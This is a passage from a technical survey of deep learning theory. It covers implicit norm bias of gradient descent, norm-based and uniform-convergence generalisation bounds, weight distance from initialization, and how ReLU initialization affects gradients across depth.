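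The two theorems are compatible because the impossibility theorem only rules out a function $R$ that ranks the fits exactly, and in the same order for every dataset. The factor-of-two bound confines the endpoint to a region, where its position can still depend on the data in a complicated way. A discrepancy of less than 0.1% is enough to rule out an exact rule, so the impossibility theorem is much weaker evidence against small norms than it may sound. A factor of two also makes little difference to generalisation. With inputs of length at most 1, 50,000 examples and a smallest fit of norm 5, the complexity of linear functions with that norm limit is at most 0.022, and doubling the limit raises this bound to 0.045.

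The proof doesn't apply to a network with one hidden unit and an output weight, $v\max(0,w\cdot x)$. For that network, Vardi and Shamir argue that a function $R$ could favour only balanced weights, with $\|w\|=|v|$, which the conservation law already guarantees when training starts near zero. Their argument rests partly on numerical runs of the three-example problem, in which the third weight again ended below zero for every small starting value they tried.

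### Random inputs in many dimensions

Typical data may behave better than a three-point example. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) study random inputs with so many dimensions that the inputs are nearly perpendicular. The paper cites an earlier proof that gradient flow finds the smallest-norm solution when the inputs are exactly perpendicular.

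Their first model is a single ReLU unit trained by ordinary gradient descent with finite steps. The unit can't output a negative number, so its best output for an example with a negative label is 0. If the starting weights are small and the unit starts out active on every example, then with high probability the trained unit fits all the positive labels and outputs 0 on the rest. The second model subtracts one ReLU unit from another. Training then splits into two separate problems, with one unit learning the positive labels and the other the negative ones.

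The endpoint is close to the smallest-norm solution but not equal to it. Let $\Lambda$ be the average squared length of an input and $N_-$ the number of negative labels. If the labels all have size about 1, the distance between the two solutions in the single-unit model is of order $\sqrt{N_-/\Lambda}$. The cause is similar to that in the three-point example. In the first step, each negatively labelled input moves the weights away from itself. This switches the unit off for that input, and the change to the weights is permanent.

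This distance shrinks as $\Lambda$ grows, but so does the length of the solution, because fitting $N_+$ nearly perpendicular inputs of squared length $\Lambda$ takes a weight vector of length about $\sqrt{N_+/\Lambda}$. If the two kinds of label are equally common, the distance is therefore a fixed fraction of the solution's length, up to constants, however many dimensions there are. So the theorem shows that the norm is about as small as it could be, but not that gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution more precisely as the dimension grows.

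The conditions are strict. For inputs that vary equally in all directions and labels of equal size, the number of dimensions must exceed a large constant times $N^2$, which is well over a million for 1,000 examples. The outcome also depends on the starting weights. When they are random, the unit begins switched off for some positive examples. In simulations by Lai and colleagues, it stayed off for those examples, and gradient descent ended at a poor local minimum.

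### A matrix with one missing entry

So far the failures to minimise the norm have been mild. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a case in which every norm goes to infinity. The task is to complete

$$W=\begin{pmatrix} u & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

where the loss depends on the three known entries and $u$ is free. The smallest choice is $u=0$. The model writes $W$ as a product of $L\ge2$ matrices, so it is a deep network without ReLUs, and gradient flow trains all the factors from a balanced start.

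The proof uses the fact that the determinant of the product never changes sign during training. Suppose it starts positive, and let $e$ be the current value of the bottom-right entry. Once the flow has nearly fitted the other two known entries, the determinant is about $ue-1$, so $ue$ must be larger than 1. Fitting the last entry requires $e$ to go to zero, so $u$ has to grow at least as fast as $1/e$. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors, so $|e|$ is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Loss}}$. Therefore $|u|$ is at least about 70 at a loss of $10^{-4}$ and about 7,000 at $10^{-8}$.

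With standard random starting weights, the determinant is positive half the time, and scaling the weights down doesn't change its sign. Starting with small weights therefore can't prevent the growth. Changing the data slightly only limits the growth. If the known bottom-right entry is 0.01 instead of 0, a fit with positive determinant still needs $|u|$ above 100. The norms of the factors stayed bounded in the matrix factorisation from the section on conservation laws, but the loss there covered every entry of the target.

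Razin and Cohen prove that the norms grow whenever the loss goes to zero, at any depth. They prove that the loss goes to zero only in the case of two factors whose product starts as a multiple of the identity matrix, but their experiments show the same behaviour in deeper products. While the norms grow, the matrix approaches rank one, because its second singular value falls like $1/u$. Razin and Cohen therefore suggest that gradient descent favours low rank, even when that requires a large norm. Low rank alone wouldn't keep the generalisation bounds small, since the spectral bounds and their rank-based refinements still contain the product of the layers' spectral norms. The example has only four entries and no ReLUs, so it shows what can happen but not what usually happens.

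### Starting from small weights

Another argument is that a network that starts with small weights keeps them small for a while, and for longer if it is deeper. By the conservation law, every layer's squared norm grows under squared error at the rate $\frac2N\sum_i(y_i-f(x_i))f(x_i)$, which is tiny when the outputs are tiny. In a chain of $L$ equal weights $r$, trained on the single example $x=1$, $y=1$, each weight grows at the rate $(1-r^L)\,r^{L-1}$.

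| Number of layers | Time for each weight to grow from 0.1 to 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 331 |
| 10 | 12.5 million |

During this wait the norm is small only because the network has learned almost nothing. The norm that matters for generalisation is the one the network has when it fits the data.

Networks trained on squared error often classify as well as those trained on cross-entropy. Poggio and Liao try to explain why in *Implicit dynamic regularization in deep networks* (2020), and develop the argument about small weights in *Explicit regularization and implicit bias in deep network classifiers* (2021). They write the network as $f=\rho f_V$, where $\rho$ is the product of the layers' Frobenius norms and $f_V$ is the same network with every layer scaled to norm 1. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, a perfect fit means $\rho\,y_i f_V(x_i)=1$ for every example. The normalised margins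 $y_i f_V(x_i)$ then all equal $1/\rho$, so the fit with the smallest $\rho$ has the largest margin.

In their model, which holds the directions of the layers at norm 1, $\rho$ obeys

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}=2\big(m-\rho\,(q+\lambda)\big),$$

up to a constant factor in the unit of time. Here $m$ is the average of $y_i f_V(x_i)$, $q$ is the average of $f_V(x_i)^2$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. If $m$ is positive, $\rho$ rises whenever it is below $m/(q+\lambda)$ and falls whenever it is above. Poggio and Liao argue that a network starting near zero will therefore usually meet the perfect fits with small $\rho$ first, and stop there.

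The equation for $\rho$ and the link between $\rho$ and the margin are solid, but it is only a prediction that $\rho$ stops growing at the smallest value that allows a perfect fit. The layers may not point in the right directions when $\rho$ reaches that value, in which case $\rho$ keeps growing. In the one-hidden-unit runs of Vardi and Shamir, which started close to zero, $\rho$ passed the minimum by a tiny amount.

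Poggio and Liao also expect training with both normalisation and weight decay to reach the minimum-norm solution whatever the starting weights. This would not be implicit regularisation, because weight decay explicitly penalises large weights, which is why, they note, it doesn't conflict with Vardi and Shamir's theorem. In their experiments on two classes of CIFAR-10, the runs with batch normalisation and weight decay behaved best, and the results of the others depended strongly on the scale of the starting weights.

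Xu, Rangamani and colleagues (2022) state more of the theory's assumptions in a later version, *Deep Classifiers trained with the Square Loss*. They prove that without weight decay, $\rho$ and the directions stop changing if the loss goes to zero. They assume that training converges and that random noise or restarts get it past bad stationary points. They also acknowledge that even with weight decay, gradient flow may never reach the smallest $\rho$. The perfect fits can form a connected valley, but $\rho$ may have to rise along it before falling to the minimum.

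Even the smallest $\rho$ can be large. Xu and colleagues trained on 10,000 images of unit length, and the largest value of $f_V$ was about 0.002, so a perfect fit needed a $\rho$ of about 500. Dividing by $\sqrt{10{,}000}$ gives 5, which is too large for a useful bound on the classification error even before any depth factor is included. They acknowledge that their bounds are vacuous, although closer to the measured error than earlier ones.

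### Step size as a limit on the norm

Everything above, apart from the work of Lai and colleagues, uses infinitely small steps. Larger steps can restrict the norm in a different way, because gradient descent can't settle at a minimum where the loss curves too sharply for its step size. Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, work out the consequences for SGD with one example per step.

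Suppose the weights are a small displacement $\delta$ away from a perfect fit, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the network's output on example $i$. A step on that example changes $\delta$ by $-\eta\,(g_i\cdot\delta)\,g_i$, which changes its squared length by

$$-\eta\,\big(2-\eta\|g_i\|^2\big)\,(g_i\cdot\delta)^2 .$$

If $\|g_i\|^2$ is larger than $2/\eta$, the step overshoots and the displacement grows. Wu and Su prove that the average of $\|g_i\|^2$ over the training set must be at most $2/\eta$ at any perfect fit where SGD is stable. Stability under full-batch gradient descent limits only the largest curvature in any direction, which can be far smaller than this average.

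In a two-layer network $\sum_j a_j\max(0,w_j\cdot x)$ the average has a simple meaning. Take random inputs of length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, pointing equally often in every direction. Each unit is on for half of them, and the average squared gradient is

$$\frac12\sum_j\big(\|w_j\|^2+d\,a_j^2\big).$$

A stable fit therefore has a weighted sum of squared weights of at most about $4/\eta$, regardless of the network's width. Wu and Su prove a version of this for finite samples, up to constants, once $N$ is somewhat larger than $d$. The sum is at least $2\sqrt d$ times the path norm $\sum_j|a_j|\|w_j\|$. From these bounds they derive that, if $N$ is at least of order $d^2$, the test loss is of order $1/(\eta^2N)$, ignoring logarithms. Their guarantee for full-batch descent with the same step size is $d$ times weaker.

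Unlike the small-start argument, this one applies from any starting point. Wu and Su deliberately started their networks with large weights, and clipped large gradients early in training to prevent divergence. With 100 hidden units, 100 input dimensions and 300 examples, the average squared gradient fell below $2/\eta$, and the path norm fell with it. Raising the step size improved the test performance of both methods. The guarantee disappears as the step size goes to zero, so it can't explain good generalisation in runs with very small steps. It also assumes that SGD converges to a perfect fit.

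Wu and Su also studied a simple model without ReLUs, in which two weights multiply to give each coefficient of a linear function. In this model, SGD's stability limits the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which favours solutions with few large coefficients, whereas the stability of full-batch descent limits only the largest absolute value. When three of the true function's 1,000 coefficients were non-zero, a larger step size sharply reduced the test error of SGD but barely changed that of full-batch descent. As the model gets deeper, the limit for SGD shifts towards the sum of the coefficients' squares, which favours sparse solutions less.

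### Noise that collapses the width

Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, show that noise can also simplify a network without selecting the smallest norm. They study infinitely wide two-layer networks trained with weight decay and added random noise, in the limit where the noise goes to zero. In this limit, the incoming weights and biases of all the hidden units line up along finitely many directions, so a network of finite width can compute the same function. Each direction divides the training inputs differently into those that switch a unit on, those that switch it off and those exactly on the boundary.

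The number of directions is at most $2P-1$, where $P$ is the number of ways a flat boundary can split the training inputs into two groups. For 20 points in general position in the plane, the limit is 381. For 1,000 points in ten dimensions it is about $5\times10^{23}$, far more than the number of units in any real network, so the theorem restricts the learned function only in small problems. In the runs of Liang and colleagues with two input dimensions, the 1,000 hidden units did collapse onto a handful of directions.

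Weight decay is again an explicit penalty, and it limits how steep the learned function can be. The theorem bounds the slope by $2(d+2)$ plus $2/\lambda$ times the average squared target. With input dimension $d=2$, targets of size 1 and weight decay $\lambda=0.01$, the bound is 208, and it goes to infinity as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Liang and colleagues describe every limit that training can approach along a sequence of settings, but they leave open whether the whole sequence converges to one of them.

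### More than two layers

Most of these theorems concern one or two layers. Razin and Cohen's theorem covers any depth, but only for networks without ReLUs. Poggio and Liao's theory covers deep ReLU networks but relies on assumptions about where training ends.

Imaizumi and Schmidt-Hieber (2022), in *On Generalization Bounds for Deep Networks based on Loss Surface Implicit Regularization*, study deep networks trained with Gaussian noise added to each step and a step size that shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$. If the expected loss is convex along certain paths leading into its minima, and several other conditions hold, then with high probability the weights enter a neighbourhood of some minimum and stay there. The networks in these neighbourhoods form a smaller set than all networks of the same architecture, which gives a generalization bound that doesn't include the number of weights. One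 term of the bound is proportional to the depth times the radius of the neighbourhoods times the largest product of spectral norms inside them, divided by $\sqrt N$. The theorem doesn't limit that product, so a network that settles near a minimum with large weights still gets a poor bound.

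## How far weights travel from their starting point

Gradient descent on a linear model converges to the perfect fit nearest its starting weights, which is the one with the smallest weight norm only if training starts at zero. Deep networks start from random weights, so how far training moves the weights may matter more than how large they end up.

### Zero is far from every random start

In a wide layer, the norm of the weights and their distance from the starting point are almost unrelated. The hidden layer of width 1024 from the earlier example starts with a Frobenius norm of 45.25. If training moves its weights a distance of 5 at right angles to the starting weights, then by Pythagoras the norm rises to 45.53, an increase of 0.6%. In a layer four times as wide, the same movement raises the norm from 90.51 to 90.65. Changes this small are not enough to distinguish a trained layer from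 an untrained one by norm alone.

Nagarajan and Kolter use this to argue against any norm measured from zero. An untrained network can't have overfitted. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, its average over 50,000 examples typically differs from its expected value by at most about 0.002. But the product of the layers' squared Frobenius norms in the same untrained network grows with the width $n$ at least like $n^{L-2}$, up to logarithms. With five layers, quadrupling the width multiplies this product by 64, so a large value after training is not evidence of overfitting.

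Two independent random starts for the layer of width 1024 lie about 64 apart, so a set containing the trained weights from every possible start must be very large. Nagarajan and Kolter propose fixing the random start first, then describing the set of weights that training reaches from it on most training sets. The simplest candidate is a ball around the start, and its radius can be measured.

### Width, label noise and sample size

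The experiments used ReLU networks with four hidden layers, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by SGD with batches of 64 examples. They varied the width, the number of training examples and the share of random labels, and measured the Euclidean distance between the starting and final weights of the whole network. So that the runs were comparable, cross-entropy training on MNIST stopped once the network classified 99% of the training examples with a margin of at least 10, and squared-error training stopped at a fixed loss.

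As the width grew, the weights' distance from their starting point mostly stayed flat or fell, though at very large widths it sometimes rose again logarithmically. The generalisation error also stayed flat or fell with width, so the distance behaved as a complexity measure should. The distance also rose with the share of random labels, and rose more steeply for larger training sets. A norm would need both properties to explain the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

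The distance also grew with the number of examples $N$, even when every label was correct. It typically grew roughly as $N$ to a power between 0.25 and 0.4, so going from 1,000 to 60,000 examples multiplies the distance by between 2.8 and 5.1. It grew faster in narrower networks and with noisier labels.

The network may be learning a rule that all the examples share while also memorising individual examples. Learning the rule takes a fixed amount of movement, however many examples there are. Memorising each example adds its own component to the movement, and $N$ such components at right angles to one another have a combined length proportional to $\sqrt N$. A mixture of the two would fit a distance that grows as $N$ to a power between 0 and 0.5.

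Nagarajan and Kolter leave open why the distance doesn't grow with width, but one of their theorems gives part of an answer. Within a given distance of the starting point, the size of the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the width. There is therefore no reason to expect the weights of a wider network to move faster, although the theorem doesn't determine when they stop. A different theorem, covered in the section on bounds computed from the training path, guarantees that the weights of extremely wide networks stay near their starting point.

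### What a small distance guarantees

For deep networks without ReLUs, a limit on the distance does give a bound that doesn't depend on the width. If the weights are within distance $r$ of a random start, Nagarajan and Kolter show that the Rademacher complexity is at most of order

$$\frac{L\,c^{L}\,(r+1)^{L}\,B}{\sqrt N},$$

where $c$ is a constant up to logarithms and $B$ is the largest input length. The distance enters to the power $L$, because it could add to the spectral norm of every layer. With five layers and a distance well above 1, the bound shrinks with more data only if the distance grows more slowly than $N^{0.1}$. At the measured powers of 0.25 to 0.4, it would grow like $N^{0.75}$ to $N^{1.5}$.

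For ReLU networks, they could not prove a width-free bound from the distance alone. Measuring distance from initialization instead of from zero in the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues removes a factor of about $\sqrt n$, but some dependence on the width remains. For deep networks, *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024) lists the bound of Bartlett and colleagues as the only earlier bound that depends on the initialization. That bound's measure of distance can also grow with the width.

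In general, staying close to the starting weights does not guarantee that a network will generalize. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* considers functions $f(Wx)$, where $f$ is a fixed 1-Lipschitz function and $W$ is within Frobenius distance 1 of a reference matrix $W_0$. For any number of points, there is a choice of $f$ and $W_0$ for which such functions can produce every labelling of those points with a margin of 0.1, even though $W_0$ has a spectral norm of only 0.28. In the construction, $W_0x_i$ encodes the index $i$ of the example, $W-W_0$ adds an encoding of the full list of labels, and $f$ looks up the $i$-th label. If $W_0$ is zero, this construction fails, and the number of examples needed to generalize has a bound independent of the size of the matrix.

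A ReLU layer is far more restricted than an arbitrary $f$. The same paper proves a bound that doesn't depend on width or input dimension for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, but it leaves open the case of deeper networks with a non-zero start. The one-hidden-layer bound of Lei and Xie does cover ReLUs. It fell below 1 in experiments on two easy tasks, telling ones from sevens in MNIST (13,007 images) and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 (10,000 images). The MNIST networks had between 64 and 262,144 hidden units. The path norm was far smaller when measured from the starting weights than from zero. But training was short, with at most 20 passes through the data on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10, so the weights had little time to move.

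### Bounds that grow with the training set

The growth with sample size is the main subject of *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019), a second paper by the same researchers. They argue that a bound should shrink with more data at about the same rate as the test error. Even the classical bound that counts weights shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. They checked whether the norm-based bounds also shrink.

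They trained their standard network, with depth 5 and width 1024, on MNIST using SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per step, again until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as $N^{0.4}$, and the product of the spectral norms grew about as fast as $N$. The generalization bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues, measured from the starting weights, grew at least as fast as $N^{0.68}$, while the test error fell like $N^{-0.43}$. With sixteen times as much data, the test error is about 3.3 times smaller, but the bounds are at least about 6.6 times larger.

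The power of 0.68 follows roughly from the other two measurements. Apart from constants, both bounds multiply the product of spectral norms by the layers' distances relative to their spectral norms, and divide by $\sqrt N$. If the growth of the product were spread evenly over the five layers, each spectral norm would grow like $N^{0.2}$, and so would each relative distance. The bounds would then grow like $N^{1+0.2-0.5}=N^{0.7}$. The growth was actually uneven, and the layer nearest the input grew fastest with $N$ in both its distance from the start and its spectral norm.

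Among other attempts to rescue the bounds, Nagarajan and Kolter replaced the margin threshold of 10, which might be too low for networks trained on more data, with the median margin. The median margin grew only like $N^{0.2}$, and the bounds still grew like $N^{0.48}$. Using the median also weakens the explanation, because it counts half of the training examples as errors. Divided by the product of spectral norms, the median margin shrank like $N^{-0.8}$. This doesn't contradict Lyu and Li's theorem, which describes how the normalised margin changes over time on one training set, not how it compares across training sets of different sizes.

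Centring the ball at a fixed point other than the start would not help much, even if that point were in the middle of all the solutions that training reaches from that start. The distance between the solutions for two independently drawn training sets also grew with $N$, in much the same way as the distance from the start. Even when two runs used the same examples in a different order, the distance between their solutions grew about as fast. Part of the travel therefore depends on the order of the examples rather than on what the network learns. The test error stayed the same all along the straight line between solutions for different training sets, which suggests that training reaches one broad basin and explores a wider part of it with more data.

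The result depends heavily on the training settings:

| Network and training | Bounds, with 16 times the data | Test error, with 16 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, width 1024, batch size 1 | 6.6 times larger | 3.3 times smaller |
| Same, using the median margin | 3.8 times larger | 3.3 times smaller |
| Batch size 32 | 1.9 times smaller | 3.4 times smaller |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | 1.2 times smaller | 2.6 times smaller |

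The bounds grew like $N^{0.94}$ at width 128 and $N^{0.79}$ at width 2000, so changing the width did not fix the problem. Batch size mattered much more. At 16,384 examples, going from large to small batches raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, while the test error fell slightly. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that the extra noise in small-batch updates moves the weights further without harming the predictions. The claim that bounds grow with the training set therefore applies only to deep networks trained with small batches. The weaker claim, that the bounds improve too slowly, held in every setting in the table.

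The growth also appeared with squared error, so it doesn't require cross-entropy, which drives the weights to infinity. Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks to an average squared error of 0.05 and found that the distance grew like $N^{0.35}$ and the product of spectral norms like $N^{0.315}$. By the same rough accounting as before, the spectral bounds would grow like $N^{0.1}$, while the test loss fell like $N^{-0.38}$. The growth doesn't require noisy labels either. Nagarajan and Kolter note that Belkin and colleagues had traced growing norms in kernel methods to label noise, but they added no noise to their own MNIST labels.

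These networks are small by current standards, and the second paper measured the growth of the published bounds only on MNIST. The distance also grows in the first paper's CIFAR-10 runs, but neither paper shows how the exponents change in modern architectures.

### A problem in which no uniform bound works

All the norm-based bounds so far are uniform convergence bounds, meaning they hold for every network in a set at once. Choosing a smaller set can tighten such a bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter prove that in some problems even the smallest possible set is too large to give a tight one.

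That set contains only the classifiers that the algorithm returns on the training sets left after discarding a small fraction $\delta$ of all possible ones. A uniform bound must cover the gap for each of these classifiers on every remaining training set, including those the classifier was not trained on.

The main example is a linear classifier $f$ whose inputs each have a signal part and a noise part. The signal is $2y\,u$, where $y$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$) and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ training examples. The noise is $D$ independent Gaussian coordinates whose squares add up to about 32. The weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 on each example to increase $y f(x)$. The signal weights end up as $2N u$, and the noise weights as the sum of all the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

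With $D=1024N$, three kinds of example get these values of $y f(x)$:

| Example | Signal | Its own noise | Noise from other examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | about $\pm1$ | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | none | about $\pm1$ | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | $-32$ | about $\pm1$ | about $-28$ |

The classifier gets every training example right and misclassifies about one in 30,000 new examples. But reversing the sign of the noise in every training example makes it misclassify all of them.

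The reversed training set is exactly as probable as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric. Discarding the reversed sets doesn't avoid the problem, since every training set is the reverse of another. If $\delta$ is below a quarter, adding up the failure probabilities shows that at least one training set remains along with its reverse. The classifier trained on the original set has almost no test error but misclassifies every point in the reversed set. Any uniform bound that covers this pair must therefore be nearly 1, although the true generalisation gap is nearly zero. The theorem holds for any sufficiently large $D$, and the required $D$ grows slightly faster than $N$.

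The standard bound for linear classifiers fails here for the reason the MNIST experiments suggest. The weight vector has length about $6\sqrt N$, the margins are about 36 and the inputs have length about 5.7, so the weight norm times the input length, divided by the margin and by $\sqrt N$, is about 0.94 for every $N$. Setting the noise weights to zero would give a classifier with few weights and a good bound, but the bound would not apply to the original classifier.

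For ReLU networks the evidence is experimental. Nagarajan and Kolter drew points in 1,000 dimensions from two concentric spheres of radii 1 and 1.1, one for each class. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on $N$ points, with $N$ between 4,000 and 65,000, and its test error fell like $N^{-0.5}$. They then projected each training point onto the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of the new points, which have the same distribution as the old ones, so the argument about reversed noise applies again. Plots show the decision boundary bulging around each training point far enough to include the nearest point on the other sphere.

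From this they conjecture that SGD finds functions that generalise because they are simple on a large scale, but that have many tiny irregularities around the training points. These irregularities would hardly affect the test error, but a uniform bound would have to account for all of them.

*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* gives an example where learning provably works without uniform convergence. It modifies the lookup-table construction so that $f$ is convex and serves as the loss. The functions can still produce every labelling of arbitrarily many points, so uniform convergence fails. But because the loss is convex in the weights, standard theory guarantees that SGD on $N$ examples comes within $1/\sqrt N$ (0.01 for 10,000 examples) of the best expected loss among matrices at distance at most 1 from the start. The distance from the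 start therefore controls generalisation here, but the proof has to analyse SGD itself.

### Ways around the theorem

In the linear example, the classifier does badly on the reversed sample and well on new data, which is the opposite of overfitting. This case counts only because the theorem is about two-sided bounds, which limit the gap between training and test error in both directions. The theorem would not apply to a bound that limited only how far the test error exceeds the training error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but say that existing techniques all give two-sided bounds and that making them one-sided is hard. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which people usually state in one direction, have the same limitation.

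*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) requires the bound to hold only for predictors with zero error on the training sample, a weaker requirement with a long history in learning theory. This excludes the pairing of the classifier with the reversed training set, on which it has 100% error. The paper shows that this form of uniform convergence can explain why some low-norm predictors that fit the training data perfectly generalise.

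Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept this failure of uniform convergence and prove another for least-squares regression with more weights than examples and noisy labels. Under suitable conditions, the test error of the minimum-norm fit approaches the variance of the noise, the lowest error any predictor can achieve. But no uniform bound that covers this fit on more than two thirds of training sets can stay below 1.5 times that variance in the same limit.

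Their remedy is to apply uniform convergence to a stand-in. If $h$ is the trained predictor and $q$ is the stand-in, the gap splits exactly into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\text{test}(h)-\text{train}(h)}_{\text{gap of } h} = \underbrace{\text{test}(q)-\text{train}(q)}_{\text{gap of } q} + \big(\text{test}(h)-\text{test}(q)\big) + \big(\text{train}(q)-\text{train}(h)\big).$$

In the regression problem, $q$ is the minimum-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Uniform convergence bounds the gap of $q$, and the other two parts can be calculated directly. For a classification problem modelled on the one with reversed noise, Negrea and colleagues construct a stand-in for the trained predictor by randomly redrawing part of the information in the training set. The approach works when one can calculate how much the stand-in differs from the trained predictor. In the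 regression problem, this calculation requires detailed conditions on how the inputs vary. There is no comparable calculation for a deep network trained on photographs.

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, dispute what the two spheres show about neural networks. Take a ReLU network whose only bias is a constant $b$ added to the output, and write its output as $g(x)+b$. Multiplying the input by 1.1 multiplies $g$ by 1.1 and leaves $b$ unchanged. Suppose squared-error training has fitted a point on the inner sphere with an output of exactly 1. Then $g(x)=1-b$, and the output directly above it on the outer sphere is

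$$1.1\,(1-b)+b = 1.1-0.1\,b .$$

The correct sign there is negative, which requires $b > 11$. For an outer training point with output $-1$, the matching inner point gets the correct sign only if $b > 10$. A network that fits the original points with a small output bias therefore misclassifies every moved point.

Bachmann and colleagues prove this for infinitely wide networks, where training reduces to a linear problem with an explicit solution. Accuracy on the moved points can take only three values, and it jumps from one to the next as the learned bias passes the two thresholds. In their analysis, the learned bias rises with more data and tends towards 21 for radii 1 and 1.1, so the failure disappears above a critical number of examples. In experiments with spheres in 100 dimensions, the jumps came at the predicted sample sizes. A larger starting bias also removed the failure without extra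 data, including in a finite network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. They conclude that the problem arises because only the input's length carries information about the class in this dataset, and that it doesn't apply directly to other data.

This explanation of the sphere experiment is convincing, and it removes the only example Nagarajan and Kolter gave of uniform convergence failing in an ordinary ReLU network. It doesn't affect the theorem about the linear classifier or the MNIST measurements, which don't depend on the spheres. It is still unknown whether the bounds are loose on MNIST because uniform convergence fails there or because the norms poorly describe the solutions SGD finds.

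The theorem also doesn't apply to training with an explicit penalty. Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with weight decay, which could suppress the useless noise weights in a problem like their linear one. For networks trained without a penalty, Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, ends by abandoning complexity measures and estimating the test error from unlabelled data.

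## How depth changes gradients before training starts

In a ReLU network with random weights, the usual claim about deep networks, that the layers nearest the input receive almost no gradient, is right about the backward signal but mostly wrong about the weight gradient. *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?* (Hanin, 2018) credits Hochreiter's 1991 diploma thesis with the first study of vanishing gradients. Glorot and Bengio (2010) measured them layer by layer in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*.

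### The backward signal

Suppose every hidden layer has $n$ units, the weights are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, there are no biases, and the network has one output. The backward signal obeys $\delta_l=D_lW_{l+1}^{\top}\delta_{l+1}$. Each entry of $W_{l+1}^{\top}\delta_{l+1}$ is a sum of independent weights multiplied by the entries of $\delta_{l+1}$, so its mean square is $\sigma^2\|\delta_{l+1}\|^2$. There are $n$ such entries, and $D_l$ sets about half of them to zero, because a unit with random incoming weights is as likely to be on as off. On average, therefore,

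$$\mathbb{E}\|\delta_l\|^2=\frac{n\sigma^2}{2}\;\mathbb{E}\|\delta_{l+1}\|^2 .$$

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, derived this factor by assuming that each layer's on-off pattern is independent of the signal coming back to it. Although the same weights determine both, Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that for a fixed input the patterns behave exactly like independent coin tosses if the weight distribution is symmetric around zero.

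With weight variance $1/n$, each layer halves the mean squared signal. After 20 layers it is $2^{-20}$, or about one millionth, of its initial value, and the signal's length is about one thousandth of its initial length. With variance $2/n$, the mean squared signal stays the same at any depth. He and colleagues proposed this variance, and the width-1024 network in the earlier examples is initialized with it.

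Older initialization rules came from networks without ReLUs. Near zero the hyperbolic tangent has a slope of about 1, so each layer multiplies the mean squared signal by $n\sigma^2$. The common practice that Glorot and Bengio examined gives the weights a variance of $1/(3n)$, which cuts the mean squared signal to a third at every layer. They proposed a variance of 2 divided by the sum of the widths of the two adjoining layers. With equal widths this is $1/n$, which preserves the signal in a tanh network but halves it in a ReLU network.

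Kaiming He and colleagues tested the two rules on image classifiers. At 22 layers, variance $1/n$ makes the signal about 2,000 times smaller than variance $2/n$ does. Both networks trained, but the one with variance $2/n$ started improving earlier. At 30 layers the factor is about 33,000. The network with variance $1/n$ stalled completely, and He's team confirmed that its gradients were all diminishing. When both rules worked, the choice hardly affected accuracy. For example, a 14-layer model ended with an error of 33.90% under one rule and 33.82% under the other.

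### The same weight gradient in every layer

Because a layer's weight gradient is an outer product, its Frobenius norm is $\|\delta_l\|\,\|h_{l-1}\|$. The activations follow the same rule as the backward signal, in the opposite direction. Each of the $n$ weighted sums in a layer has mean square $\sigma^2\|h_{l-1}\|^2$, and the ReLU keeps half of the total, so each layer multiplies the mean squared length of the activations by $n\sigma^2/2$. The activations entering layer $l$ have passed through $l-1$ layers and the backward signal through $L-l$, which gives

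$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial W_l}\Big\|_F^2=\Big(\frac{n\sigma^2}{2}\Big)^{l-1}\Big(\frac{n\sigma^2}{2}\Big)^{L-l}\|x\|^2=\Big(\frac{n\sigma^2}{2}\Big)^{L-1}\|x\|^2 .$$

The layer number $l$ has dropped out. The table shows a network with 20 hidden layers, variance $1/n$ and an input of length 1.

| Weight layer | Mean squared activation entering | Mean squared backward signal | Mean squared weight gradient |
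|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $9.5\times10^{-7}$ | $9.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| 6 | 0.031 | $3.1\times10^{-5}$ | $9.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| 11 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 | $9.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| 21 | $9.5\times10^{-7}$ | 1 | $9.5\times10^{-7}$ |

Depth has shrunk the gradients of all the layers together. The chain of equal weights in the first section behaved in the same way.

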